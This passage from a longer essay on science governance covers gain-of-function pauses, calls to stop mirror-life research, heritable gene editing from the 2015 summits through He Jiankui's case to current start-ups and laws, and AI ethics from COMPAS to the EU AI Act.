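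Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, strengthened the critics' case. That October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and asked the philosopher Michael Selgelid for a separate paper on the ethics. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a panel in the health department to review such projects before the NIH paid for them. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first few years, partly because the NIH decided which projects to send it.

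COVID-19 then made the subject partisan. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an animal or a laboratory accident, although Cobb considers it a mistake to blame gain-of-function work. On 5 May 2025, a day before a broader policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He also suspended such research in the United States until his staff wrote a new policy, and threatened violators with up to five years without federal research money. His staff missed the 120-day deadline. The order also asked for a plan to cover privately funded research, which federal rules had mostly not covered since 1976.

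### Stopping mirror life before it exists

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. Mirror life would be organisms made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made such an organism. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

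In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries argued in *Science* that scientists should not create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence of safety. They feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread among people, animals and plants. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their conclusion. The scientists at Asilomar had also ruled out a few experiments, but they offered a suitable level of containment for most others.

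Scientists give up unusually little by not creating mirror life. WHO sees few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists may be able to make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, without a living organism. No industry depends on mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the people who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and several American funders have said they will not pay for it. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had already finished their experiments, which a funder had approved.

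So far, the law does little to restrain work on mirror bacteria. The convention forbids governments to make them as weapons, but it allows work that has a peaceful purpose, and a scientist who made them out of curiosity would have one. Restraint therefore depends mainly on funders and on scientists' reputations.

Scientists also disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. Some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a living mirror organism, and another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. John Evans, the sociologist who wrote about thin debate in bioethics, and four colleagues have proposed that researchers agree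 on points at which to stop and think. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that this procedure suits legitimate researchers but neglects anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe. That objection is a good reason to stop early, because a malicious group would have less left to do if legitimate scientists had already completed much of the work.

Many of the efforts to turn the warning into policy involve one organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 of the 38 original authors. It asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. It also provides the secretariat for a group drafting policy recommendations, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* explains. This is close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community, and it has moved quickly. But governments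 may reasonably want a second opinion from people who had not already made up their minds. The policy group's four leaders do come from several countries, and one of them, Chenli Liu, heads a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His involvement could matter a lot because China has funded mirror-life projects and American funders cannot stop work in laboratories they do not fund.

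## Heritable gene editing and the ethics summits, 2015–2026

By early 2015 a well-equipped fertility laboratory could try CRISPR on a human embryo. This worried some of the biologists who had helped write the rules on recombinant DNA. This time they met with ethicists instead of drawing up containment levels, and over the next eight years scientific academies held three international summits on whether and when anyone should make a gene-edited baby.

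### Why the problem went to ethicists

An edited embryo can do harm only if a doctor transfers it to a womb, since it cannot escape from a laboratory and infect people. Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains in *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that research and treatment are unusually close together in this field because they are separated mostly by a choice about what to do with the embryo. Containment measures such as airlocks and weakened bacteria cannot control that choice.

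Bioethicists were also used to discussing the kinds of harm that people feared. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* (Wiley, Cheek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 223 publications. About 63 per cent raised concerns about unintended mutations or mosaicism, in which an embryo has a mixture of differently edited cells. About 41 per cent raised harm to future generations, about a quarter discussed eugenics, and weapons were mentioned only in passing.

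Governments mostly saw the matter the same way. In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing among threats from weapons of mass destruction, but he was worried about harmful biological agents rather than edited babies. No military wanted edited children, so none paid strategists to think about them. Bioethicists, however, already had commissions, journals and decades of argument about embryos.

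### From "whether" to "not yet"

In January 2015 a group of prominent biologists and ethicists held a retreat in Napa, California. Hurlbut explains in *Limits of Responsibility* (2015) that they were responding to rumours that researchers in China had used CRISPR on human embryos. Their discussion led to *A Prudent Path Forward*, the warning that Berg, Baltimore and Doudna signed.

In April 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University confirmed the rumours by publishing an attempt to edit the gene behind beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in embryos that could never have become babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) recounts that Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended this as basic research, while most Western scientists disapproved. But almost everyone agreed that nobody should start a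 pregnancy with an edited embryo.

American, British and Chinese academies organised the first summit, in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, wrote that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes both conditions in full. Scientists could work on the first condition themselves, but the second gave everyone else a say in whether to go ahead at all. The committee did not explain how anyone would know that a consensus existed.

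In 2017 a committee of the US academies took a more permissive view, concluding that trials could one day be acceptable for serious diseases if parents had no reasonable alternative. Researchers would have to change the gene to a version already common in the population, publish what they were doing, and monitor the children and their descendants. The public would help review the risks and benefits continually, but trials would no longer need its agreement to start.

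The organising committee of the second summit, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, judged the risks too great to permit trials "at this time", but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. Mills noticed that broad societal consensus was much less prominent than in 2015. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

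Each step was small and had a reasonable defence. Listing the evidence needed for a trial can show that nobody has it yet, but it also implies that someone should collect it. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the ethicist Andrea Martani and colleagues that the debate has narrowed from whether the technology is desirable to how to manage something supposedly inevitable.

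The third summit, held in London in March 2023, when three children with edited genes were already alive, partly reversed this. Its organising committee called heritable editing unacceptable for now and wrote that public debate still had to resolve whether to use it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* quotes the committee's finding that neither the evidence of safety nor the policy debate was complete.

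### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In 2017 his team began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team offered them fertility treatment, care and allowances worth about $40,000. Just after fertilising each egg, the team injected it with CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Some people are born without a working copy of the gene and strongly resist infection.

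On 25 November 2018, just before the Hong Kong summit, He Jiankui announced in online videos the birth of twin girls he called Lulu and Nana. Another woman was already pregnant, and her child was born in 2019.

The medical case for the edits was weak. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that HIV specialists immediately pointed out that doctors could already stop a father from infecting his child. One way is to wash the virus from the sperm, which He Jiankui's team did. His data suggested that one twin still had a normal copy of CCR5, which would leave her with little or no protection. Neither girl had the exact mutation that naturally protects some people, so nobody knew how well the new versions would work or what else they might do.

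He Jiankui wrote that the ethics committee of a private hospital, Shenzhen Harmonicare, had approved the study in March 2017. The hospital denied ever reviewing it and said that someone had forged the signatures, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, and other rules limited fertility treatment for parents with HIV. The team probably swapped blood samples to get around those limits, and probably hid the nature of the study from many of the fertility staff.

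*Making sense of it all* discusses a "circle of trust" of scientists and others outside He Jiankui's team who had heard the basic facts before the announcement. One was Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies. Mello learned of a pregnancy in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved, but he did not make the news public. Stanford University investigated three of its researchers who had been in contact with He Jiankui, and found that they had not taken part in his work and had raised serious concerns with him.

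*Making sense of it all* asks whether such people were complicit, in the sense of knowingly contributing to a wrong. Silence could count as a contribution if speaking up would probably have stopped the experiment. That may be true of anyone who knew before the embryos were transferred. It is less clear for those who learned of a pregnancy already under way, when exposure could also have harmed the mother. None of them had an obvious place to report it. A worried scientist could have written to He Jiankui's university or to a Chinese ministry, but no international body was responsible for receiving such reports.

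He Jiankui claimed to be working within the academies' guidance, and his application for ethics approval cited the 2017 American report. He could say that HIV was a serious disease, that he had tested the method on animals and that the parents had signed consent forms. But he treated meeting a few of the report's criteria as permission, when the report required all of them. The criteria also included that there be no reasonable alternative, that the new version of the gene be common and harmless, and that the work be open to scrutiny, and his experiment failed all three.

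In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no criminal law against making a gene-edited baby.

### Did the ethics bodies fail?

Baltimore told the Hong Kong summit that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. He seems right, because the main purpose of the 2015 statement was to prevent the birth of a gene-edited child. The academies had described a responsible trial, but they had no way to detect trials that fell short of that description. They also relied on researchers caring what leading scientists thought of them. Mills notes that CRISPR was easy enough for someone on the fringes of the profession to use, whereas the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference could gather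 in one building nearly everyone able to splice genes.

The ethics bodies gave He Jiankui language he could use to defend his work more than they gave him a motive. He hid the work from fertility staff and relied on a forged approval, so he would probably not have obeyed a stricter report. A harsher view is that the ethics bodies encouraged him, because the 2017 report gave ambitious researchers reason to think that the first edited baby might one day be acceptable. He seems to have hoped that the world would forgive whoever went first, and in his announcement he said he was willing to take criticism on the families' behalf.

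The ethics bodies did better after the births. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes near-universal condemnation, including from He Jiankui's university and from 122 Chinese scientists who signed an open statement. Nobody has credibly announced another edited baby since the third child. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but the authorities did not approve it and he did not go ahead. Fear of prison may explain much of this restraint. Still, prosecutors and officials acted after scientists had made clear that the experiment was indefensible, which the scientists could do quickly because they had already agreed on a standard. Their response came too late for the first three children, but it helped prevent further cases.

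### Guidance, treaties and laws

The summit statements are non-binding guidance, or soft law, but binding law on heritable editing is older than CRISPR. The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. By 2019 the convention was binding in 29 countries.

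Article 13 is an ethics rule in the form of a treaty. An arms control treaty has to reassure each side that its rival is not cheating, because cheating could bring a military advantage. France loses nothing strategically if a clinic in another country edits an embryo, so the convention has no inspectors and does not need matching concessions. Each government applies the rule to its own doctors. Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not joined the convention, although Britain and Germany ban heritable editing under their own laws. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that legal scholars dispute whether Article 13 bans every form of germline editing.

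Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. The US Congress has never passed a permanent ban. Since late 2015, it has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such a trial is illegal without FDA permission. But the rider lapses unless Congress renews it, and in 2019 a House subcommittee briefly dropped it.

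China now has the more direct law. Its revised Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Guidelines issued in 2024 also require institutions to review the ethics and risks of editing research. But Zou and colleagues find that several agencies have overlapping responsibilities and that patients and the public have little part in making the rules.

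South Africa, by contrast, published research guidelines in May 2024 that set out a regulated route for heritable editing and anticipated eventual clinical use. The drafters had consulted only research ethics committees, and they had few allies once academic critics pointed out that the guidelines envisaged gene-edited children. The council responsible revoked the guidelines in July 2025.

In 2021, the WHO tried to fill the gaps of 2018 with a framework that recommended a registry of trials, international cooperation and a confidential way to report suspected misconduct. The framework also proposed a review of progress after three years, but Borham and colleagues found that the WHO had published no such review by the end of 2025. Because the registry is voluntary, it would mainly attract researchers who have no reason to conceal their work.

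A criminal ban makes the penalty clear in advance, which China's guidelines had not done in 2018. But a ban applies only in the country that passes it, so a company can look for a country without one.

### Companies and the ten-year moratorium

In 2019 Paul Berg, CRISPR co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier and others asked governments to agree voluntarily not to approve heritable editing for a fixed period while they built an international framework. Governments did not adopt the proposal. In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (an industry group) and two scientific societies, called for a ten-year global moratorium.

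The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also calls for stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment. These measures are more practical than most summit recommendations because suppliers and journals could apply some of them without a treaty. However, the organizations have a commercial interest in the matter. Their members develop treatments for patients already born, which can cost $2 million or more, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their field. Cheap embryo editing might also compete with their products. The organizations may still be right about safety, but these interests are a reason to check their claims that nobody needs the technology.

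Within weeks, start-ups were seeking money and publicity for what the groups wanted to stop. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she had deliberately named her company Manhattan Project because she thought ending genetic disease was as significant as the original. The company soon became Manhattan Genomics. Bootstrap Bio, in California, also advertised the prospect of smarter and taller children. Its co-founder talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

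According to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its founders quarrelled about where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics. That September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its methods on cells in New York.

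The best-funded company is Preventive, in San Francisco, which raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it will establish whether editing is safe before selling it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered doing experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

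Two companies failed, one because it ran out of money and the other after a dispute. The moratorium does not explain these failures, but the law and the stigma may have made it harder to raise money. One venture investor said ethical concerns kept his firm away, and a founder of Manhattan Genomics blamed regulatory uncertainty.

Private money matters more in heritable gene editing than it did in recombinant DNA research. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so the NIH cannot use grants to enforce safety rules as it could in the 1970s. The ban spares taxpayers from funding work that many of them oppose, but it also gives the government much less influence over how researchers do it.

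### The Columbia embryos

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University released a study of base editing in human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and an early embryo often repairs the cut badly, losing large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. A base editor changes one chemical letter into another without cutting both strands. Egli's group changed letters in two genes, one that affects cholesterol and one for a type of haemoglobin made before birth.

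Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, reports that the edits were efficient and avoided the large chromosomal damage, but that mosaicism and edits in the wrong places still occurred. The researchers called clinical use "premature". The study has since appeared in *Nature*. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* adds that the team grew stem cells from edited six-day-old embryos, which gave them enough DNA for a detailed check.

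This is progress on one of the oldest safety objections, but it also brings research and business closer together. Zimmer (2026) reported that Nucleus Genomics, whose chief clinical officer is a co-author, would support the next stage. Nucleus sells embryo screening, including predictions of intelligence and eye colour, for $9,999 and hopes to offer editing later.

Egli has said that scientists provide the data and then let others take over the discussion. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the biologist Paul Knoepfler (2026) disagrees and wants scientists closely involved. He would allow laboratory work like Egli's and pause heritable use, roughly the position of the 2015 summit.

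### The case for proceeding and the case against

In *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, the bioethicist Kevin Smith (2024) argues for going ahead with heritable editing. Most people who want children want them to be genetically their own. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, but this fails if every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Smith adds that every child is born with about 70 new mutations, so editing should not have to be perfect. He compares the outcry over He Jiankui with early hostility to test-tube babies, and argues that delay deprives future children of a benefit.

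The comparison with natural mutations is partly fair, because nobody demands a flawless genome from ordinary parents. But a doctor is responsible for any mutation that editing causes, while nobody chooses a natural one. The analogy with test-tube babies is even weaker in He Jiankui's case, because his patients could have had healthy children without editing.

Opponents say that hardly anyone needs the technology. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that it might help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere. In 2020 the international commission that the American and British academies set up after the He Jiankui case estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa the mutations behind sickle cell disease. These couples do need the technology, although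 many could not afford fertility treatment.

Some enthusiasts agree with opponents that screening already deals with most disease, but see this as a reason to pursue enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry made this argument, claiming on a slide that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". If he is right about demand, a company that starts with rare diseases will soon have a strong commercial reason to offer enhancement too. It would have trouble enhancing traits such as intelligence, however, because they depend on very many genes and on a child's surroundings.

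Safety depends largely on mosaicism. Smith thinks clinics could test five to ten cells from each edited embryo and discard embryos with harmful errors. If one cell in ten carried such an error, testing five cells at random would miss it 59 per cent of the time, and testing ten would miss it 35 per cent. The cells also come from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, so a clean result is only indirect evidence about the child. The 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell. Editing sperm or egg precursor cells first, and testing them before fertilisation, might eventually avoid the problem.

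In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) restate the case for waiting at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. On present evidence they are right about safety, and that is enough to rule out starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Their argument about medical need is weaker, because a treatment that works is worth having even if only a few thousand couples need it. If researchers solve the safety problem, the case for a general ban will depend mostly on how editing would affect everyone else.

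### The Global Observatory's reset

The 2015 summit had left that question to societal consensus, and nobody has found a good way to look for one. In a 2020 Pew survey that supporters of editing often cite, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. About half of the publications that Wiley and colleagues reviewed called for more public engagement, often with little explanation of what that meant.

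The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that grew out of a 2017 meeting at Harvard, objects that the summits began with scientists describing what was possible and left the public to react. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff 2025), the organisers of the Observatory's May 2025 summit called for setting aside this "science-and-technology first approach". According to the *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* (2025), they proposed a charter that would start from human dignity and the common good, and would reconsider who benefits from innovation and what limits research should have. This is an attempt to revive the thick debate about ends that official bioethics had mostly dropped.

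Hurlbut, who helped organise the meeting, gives an example of what a safety review would miss. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination might be offered an edit that changes a future child's skin colour. The parent could find this abhorrent and still feel obliged to accept it for the child's sake. Even if the decision were left to individuals, they would not be choosing freely, because each family that accepted would add to the pressure on others.

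The example is persuasive, but a discussion that begins with dignity may never reach agreement. Some people think dignity forbids altering the genes a child inherits, and others think it requires sparing a child from disease. Legislators would still have to choose between these views, and the charter would not be binding until they did.

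## AI ethics principles, boards and company teams, 2016–2026

AI ethics developed around systems that courts, employers and police were already using, whereas the gene editing summits debated a procedure that almost nobody had tried. The field's first major subject was discrimination, and many of its practitioners worked for the companies whose products they examined.

### Biased systems and two new conferences

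In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists and statisticians soon showed that both claims could be true.

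Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80 per cent of flags are correct and the program catches 80 per cent of future offenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. A useful program can equalise all three percentages only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or it makes no mistakes. Otherwise, someone has to make a non-technical decision about which kind of fairness matters most.

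Other problems, such as the uneven accuracy of face-analysis software, were easier to fix. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) credits visible harms of this kind with giving AI ethics much of its momentum. Two conferences began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society (AIES) and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT). They brought computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 1,775 papers published by the two conferences up to July 2025. Researchers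 who worried mainly about future, more powerful systems formed a largely separate community.

### Eighty-four sets of principles

Companies and governments responded to the same scandals by publishing principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18.

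The survey sorted their contents into eleven principles:

| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document, but the first five appeared in more than half. These counts overstate the agreement. Documents that called for transparency, for example, disagreed about whether developers should disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or even investments in AI. To increase transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

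The survey also covered the world unevenly. The United States and Britain together produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Jobin and her colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so they would have missed anything available only in Chinese.

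### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many of these lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics Beauchamp and Childress published in 1979. An expert group appointed by the European Commission, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because medicine had four things that AI development lacked.

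Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's employees have duties to its shareholders, and the people its system judges may not be its customers. Over medicine's long history as a profession, doctors have also learned in some detail what good conduct requires. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never meet anyone their work harms, and often cannot trace a failure to one person's decision.

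The third difference is that medicine has tested ways of putting principles into daily practice, such as review committees and precedents. AI developers had tried comparable methods mostly in universities. Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional association can go on programming. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

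The history of bioethics supports this argument, but it also suggests that the four differences are not equally important. The Tuskegee doctors already had a profession and a duty to their patients, and neither protected the men in the study. Sanctions therefore probably did more than professional culture to protect research subjects, because review boards could block federally funded research. That makes the problem harder for AI, because the largest developers pay for their own research and don't depend on grants.

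Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for police, and judging whole businesses as well as individual engineers. Licensing would provide the missing sanction, but he conceded that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

### The "ethics owners"

Companies had meanwhile begun hiring people to put ethics into practice. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 of them at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California, and added observations from their own fieldwork. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. The others led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and most had trained in computer science. The study calls them "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, the person responsible for a project "owns"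 it.

Most of them said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, and many struggled to establish what their company meant by ethics or which executive they should report to. They also had to work within three beliefs common across the industry, which the study calls logics.

The first, meritocracy, is the belief that the industry's success shows the ability of its people. It encourages companies to trust engineers' judgement about social harm and to dismiss critics who know less about the technology. Technological solutionism treats an ethical problem as a defect that a checklist or software can repair. The main objection, which Moss gave in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), is that many of the hardest problems come from products that work exactly as intended. Market fundamentalism is the belief that customers and investors set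 the limit on what a company can do. One ethics owner said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it.

Metcalf and colleagues feared that a company that treats ethics as a series of manageable risks might approve each one until they add up to a disaster, as NASA's engineers and managers did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They also feared that companies could copy each other's responses to public scandals and share the same blind spots, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

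That silence also limits the study, because outsiders would seldom hear about an ethics owner who quietly stopped a bad product, and 17 interviews cannot show how often this happened. The interviews are better evidence of what ethics owners felt able to propose. Ethics owners found it easier to argue for preventing a scandal than for giving up revenue.

### Google's council and the fate of company teams

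Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced an external advisory council of eight people, including philosophers, computer scientists and a former diplomat, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met.

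The council collapsed in a dispute over its membership, so nobody learned whether Google would have taken its advice. But Google had chosen the members and set their task, and it could close the council whenever it became embarrassing, whereas a university that depends on federal grants cannot close the board that reviews its medical research for that reason.

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google was a better test of a company ethics team's independence, because it followed a dispute over research. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was building. The risks included the models' energy use, the prejudices in their training text and how easily their fluent writing misleads people. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names, saying that it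 ignored relevant research. She set conditions for staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, and she says it fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company, after she had searched her correspondence for evidence about Gebru's treatment. The FAccT conference published the paper that March and suspended Google as a sponsor.

Other ethics teams were closed or broken up in 2022 and 2023. Twitter's ethics researchers had published evidence in 2021 that the company's photo-cropping program favoured white people over Black people, and Twitter largely stopped using it. Elon Musk cut the team after he bought the company in 2022. Microsoft closed one ethics team in March 2023 but kept the office that wrote its rules for responsible AI. Later that year Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to work on generative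 AI. Google revised its AI principles in February 2025 and removed a promise not to build AI for weapons.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its outside ethics board more influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although the board had just voted against even a limited trial with police. Nine members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project.

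These cases suggest that a company board or team can change a product when the company does not badly need the feature, as with photo cropping. Outside members can also put pressure on the company by resigning over a decision. Boards and teams have little protection when their advice threatens the company's main plans or when new owners want to save money.

### Audits, documentation and research review

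AI ethics researchers had more lasting success with tools that people outside a company could use. A year after Buolamwini and Gebru's test, a second audit found that all three companies they had named had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, still misclassified 31 and 23 per cent of these women respectively. The difference suggests that publicity contributed to the improvement, although image recognition was also getting better everywhere.

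Audits have worked less well when required by law. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audit reports, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software.

Gebru and Mitchell also helped create two standard forms of documentation. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and what it should be used for. A model card lists a model's intended uses, its known limits and its test results for different groups of people. Leading developers now publish longer versions called system cards, but they still choose most of what goes into them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts system cards among the foundations of its governance.

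In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible social effects of their work. It later replaced these statements with a checklist and sent papers that raised ethical concerns to ethics reviewers. Stanford University went further and made a review of social harms a condition of some AI grants. In a survey after the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. Stanford's review panel considered wider social effects that medical review boards leave out, but it could influence only researchers seeking those grants.

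### From principles to the EU AI Act

The European Union turned parts of its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines into law with the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and recognising emotions at work or school. It sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can borrow money. Sellers of hiring software, for example, will have to check their data for bias, keep records and design the product so that a person can oversee it.

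Those conditions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies complained about the burden, and many of the technical standards were unfinished. In June 2026 Parliament approved amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments delay the conditions until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They also ban "nudifier" programs, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which is useful because it is hard to test for racial bias without data on people's race.

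Other parts of the law are in force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that from 2 August 2026 chatbots must tell users that they are not human, and makers of deepfakes must label them. On the same day the Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and order a model off the market. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. National enforcement is further behind. 高 adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

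The field's transparency principles therefore gained legal force sooner than its fairness principles. Europe can already penalise an unlabelled deepfake, but the special duties for hiring and credit software, the kind of system that gave rise to AI ethics, are still a year away. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought time. Critics who want stricter rules can agree with her about the delay.

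Mittelstadt had written that the principles could count as a success if they led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users. The Act partly meets that test. It has real penalties, but it regulates AI mainly as a product and does not require developers to put users' interests first.

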